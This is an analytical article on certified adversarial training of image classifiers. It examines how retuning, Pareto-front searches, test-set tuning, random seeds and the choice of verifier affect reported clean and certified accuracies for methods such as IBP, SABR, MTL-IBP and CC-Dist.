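IBP's certified accuracy rose by 3.14 points, from 52.85% to 55.99%, with no new algorithm. New algorithms have often reported smaller gains at this radius. SABR improved on the best earlier network by 0.87 points, and MTL-IBP on STAPS by 0.26. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank but remained large, going from 10.39 points to 8.42 in certified accuracy and from 13.27 to 11.33 in clean accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, where the differences were already small, the best recent method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 points to 0.15.

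The retuning in CTBench also lowered clean accuracy for five of the six methods. MTL-IBP gained 1.17 points of certified accuracy and lost 1.29 points of clean accuracy, so it moved along its trade-off between the two. CROWN-IBP likewise gained 3.14 points and lost 3.92.

Tuning seems to have mattered more than the corrected code, at least in the one case where Mao and colleagues could compare them. IBP's published certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the corrected code, and tuning raised that to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that nobody can fully separate the two effects, because the corrections allow settings that the old code did not.

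### From single networks to Pareto fronts

One network Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network trained with that method dominates. The published MTL-IBP network, with 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, dominates the published SABR network, with 79.24% and 62.84%. Neither the published MTL-IBP network nor the CTBench version dominates the other, so each belongs on MTL-IBP's front until another MTL-IBP network dominates it.

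Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare whole fronts, because a comparison of single networks depends on which trade-off each team happened to choose. They searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with multi-objective Bayesian optimisation:

1. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings and measure both accuracies.
2. Fit a statistical model for each accuracy that predicts it from the settings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
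3. Pick the combination with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, the area covered by all pairs of accuracies that the front dominates.
4. Train that network, add its results to the data and repeat, up to 100 networks in total.

Suppose the front consists of two networks. The first has 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and the second has 75% and 64%. The front's hypervolume, measured from zero, is 80 × 60 + 75 × 4 = 5,100. Adding a network with 78% clean and 63% certified accuracy would raise it to 80 × 60 + 78 × 3 + 75 × 1 = 5,109. Adding one with 79% and 59% would not change it, because the first network is more accurate on both measures.

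The team ran each search three times, which gave 300 networks per method and benchmark. They set minimum accuracies to avoid useless extremes and used only fast, incomplete verification during the search. They then ran a complete verifier on the networks in the resulting front, skipping near-duplicates.

For some of the methods that rely most on complete verification, the fast check poorly predicts how networks will rank under it. Among MTL-IBP's front networks, the correlation between the fast and complete rankings was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, so the search may have missed better networks at 2/255.

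The next table compares CTBench's main results with networks on the new fronts. Each network from the fronts has certified accuracy at least as high as its CTBench counterpart's, or at most 0.4 points lower.

| Benchmark | Method | CTBench | Front network | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | +1.69 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 77.69 / 57.11 | +10.09 |
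| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | +4.10 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | +1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | +2.47 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 | +6.86 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 | +2.22 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | −0.10 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | +7.47 |
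| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 | +2.38 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 | +11.52 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | +3.83 |

At 2/255, every point on the combined front comes from SABR or MTL-IBP. SABR leads at high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 64.61%, by 0.12 points. SABR's clean accuracy of 81.96% is slightly above the average for CC-Dist (81.59%) and for every other distilled network at this radius.

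At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front and differ only modestly. IBP and CROWN-IBP lead at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP lead at high certified accuracy. The most accurate IBP network has 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy. It certifies slightly more images than COLT and IBP-R, two later methods that certify about 27.5%, and its clean accuracy is more than 9 points higher than theirs.

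On TinyImageNet, one MTL-IBP network reaches 30.67% certified accuracy, 2.48 points more than AD-CERT, the 2026 method that distils a teacher's probabilities. A SABR network with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy beats AD-CERT on both measures. Tuning may not explain the whole improvement, since Kaulen and colleagues don't mention the coarser final convolution that Mao and colleagues used on this dataset. The four distilled methods that De Palma tested still have the highest clean accuracy, with averages between 43.85% and 44.19%.

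### Which settings made the difference?

For IBP and CROWN-IBP, much of the improvement came from an old setting, κ, the weight of the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. Gowal and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 1/2 during training in 2018, but later papers often dropped the ordinary loss. In the IBP network with 62.20% clean accuracy, κ was about 3/4 at the end of training. Like the attack loss in MTL-IBP, the ordinary loss in IBP allows looser bounds in return for higher clean accuracy.

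CTBench itself under-tuned the newer methods. Mao and colleagues mostly kept SABR's box size from earlier papers, which was a tenth of the full radius at 2/255. The network with 81.96% clean accuracy used about a hundredth of the radius. For MTL-IBP, they tried no interval weight below 0.01, but the later search's best weights at 2/255 were close to 0.002.

Even the wider search may have missed better settings. On TinyImageNet, the best MTL-IBP networks used a weight of 0.001, the smallest value in the search range. Kaulen and colleagues also trained with batches of 512 images to make full use of their processors, although their early tests suggested that large batches hurt certified training.

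### Choosing settings on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as a "seemingly common practice" in certified training. They call it clearly problematic but do the same in their main results to keep those results comparable. A test set is meant to measure how well a network classifies images that played no part in its design. If researchers try hundreds of settings and keep those that score best on the test images, the best score is partly due to luck.

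If 20 of the settings tried were equally good and their measured accuracies varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best of the 20 would score about 0.56 points above their true average. Many of the published differences in accuracy are smaller than that.

To measure how much tuning on the test set had helped, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The paper plots the loss but gives no figures for its size. The experiment may also exaggerate the loss, because the paper does not mention retraining the chosen networks on all 50,000 images. If the team didn't retrain them, those networks learned from 10,000 fewer images than the networks tuned on the test set.

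Tuning on the test set makes the clean-accuracy gap look smaller than it is, unless the baseline benefits equally. The baseline, an undefended CNN7, probably benefits less, because it has fewer settings to tune and nobody competes to raise its accuracy.

### Luck between training runs

Two networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds end up with different accuracies. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers reported only the best of three training runs for each network. For normally distributed results, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviations of certified accuracy in CTBench at 2/255 range from 0.09 to 0.68 points, so reporting the best of three would add between 0.1 and 0.6 points to certified accuracy on average.

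CTBench's main results come from one fixed random seed, and luck affects them too. At 2/255, four of the six certified accuracies are at least 0.25 points above the three-run mean, and none is more than 0.10 below it. One would expect this if the chosen settings happened to suit that seed. Using the three-run mean, IBP's gain in certified accuracy over the published result falls from 3.14 points to 2.47, and its clean accuracy does not improve.

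The Pareto fronts have the same weakness, because the search trained each combination of settings only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the front networks at 2/255 with three seeds, some dominated others, so a few had been on the front by luck. The largest standard deviation was about half a point, and the team treats only larger differences as meaningful. By that rule, the retuned SABR and CC-Dist are tied at 2/255 on both accuracies.

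De Palma reports means with 95% confidence intervals. At 8/255, CC-Dist's mean certified accuracy is 35.05% ± 0.50 points. Nearly every ReLU network in the record since 2021 falls inside that interval, so the ranking of those networks by certified accuracy means very little.

Different methods often succeed and fail on the same images, which reduces the effect of sampling error on comparisons between them. At 2/255, all six CTBench networks certified 4,311 of the 10,000 test images, and another 2,350 were certified by none of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 507 and 35. A new set of test images would therefore raise or lower all the methods' scores together, but variation between training runs can still change their ranking.

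### How much depends on the verifier?

Switching between fast and complete verification entirely changes the ranking at 2/255. The table gives the certified accuracy of three CTBench networks under increasingly precise verification methods.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
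| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

IBP would be the best of the three by a wide margin with either kind of fast bound. The newer methods lead only with the slower complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to focus on networks that take little compute to verify.

Once researchers use a complete verifier, the time limit matters much less. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image, and the other two teams mostly allowed 1,000. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 lowered certified accuracy somewhat but left largely the same networks on the fronts. For SABR at 2/255, the shorter limit also cut total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227. On TinyImageNet, keeping largely the same networks on the fronts required a limit of about 250 seconds.

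The choice of complete verifier also matters little. Mao and colleagues ran two, MN-BaB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10 networks, and the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. If other networks behave similarly, the verifier probably doesn't explain the 4.63 points of certified accuracy that CC-Dist lost when Melis and colleagues retrained it, and the teacher and the training code are more likely causes.

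### Outdated leaderboards

Public rankings show little of this. Mao and colleagues note that the benchmark in the survey by Li, Xie and Li gives best certified accuracies of 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although later methods had passed 93% and 62%. RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking contains a single certified network, from 2020. A public list of certified results has no ℓ∞ entry newer than 2024 and mixes networks trained with and without extra data. It also ranks by certified accuracy alone, so a method that gained ten points of clean accuracy but certified the same number of images would not rank any higher.

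### Which conclusions about the gap hold?

How much of the clean-accuracy gap has been closed depends on how much certified accuracy one is willing to give up. The table compares CC-Dist with the most accurate network that Kaulen and colleagues list for each benchmark. Both count as progress because they have higher clean and certified accuracy than the first result. The baseline is the undefended CNN7.

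| Benchmark | First result | CC-Dist | Share closed | Most accurate front network | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.28 / 53.89 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 58% | SABR, 83.10 / 60.03 | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.67 / 21.78 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 42% | IBP, 62.20 / 28.33 | 54% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.82 / 15.86 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 80% | SABR, 42.27 / 23.13 | 72% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 13-point rise in clean accuracy since 2018 is far too large for luck or test-set tuning to explain. Methods that combine attacks with interval bounds also keep their advantage over IBP after IBP is retuned, since the most accurate retuned IBP network reaches only 75.26% clean and 54.29% certified accuracy. How much each later method contributed is less certain. A retuned version of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, has 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, both within two points of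 the best network of 2022.

The value of distillation at this radius is also uncertain. De Palma's experiments show that a teacher helps when the other settings stay the same, but SABR reached the same level through tuning alone. A tuning search that included a teacher could test whether the two gains add together. The case for distillation is stronger on TinyImageNet, because none of the listed networks on the front matches CC-Dist's clean accuracy.

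At 8/255, ReLU networks reach roughly 55% clean accuracy when researchers insist on certifying 35% of images, but they can exceed that if they certify fewer. An MTL-IBP network with 58.82% clean and 32.55% certified accuracy beats the 2018 IBP network on both measures and closes 19% of the gap that IBP left, compared with 10% for CC-Dist. The plateau in certified accuracy looks firmer, since 300 trials per method raised the best result only to 35.74%.

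Neither study covers SortNet, the ℓ2 networks or ImageNet64, so those records still come mostly from settings that the methods' developers chose. A wider search may improve results most on ImageNet64, because lowering the interval weight there came with about 3 points more clean accuracy even without a teacher. The search would also be hardest to carry out there, because verifying a single network takes about two weeks.
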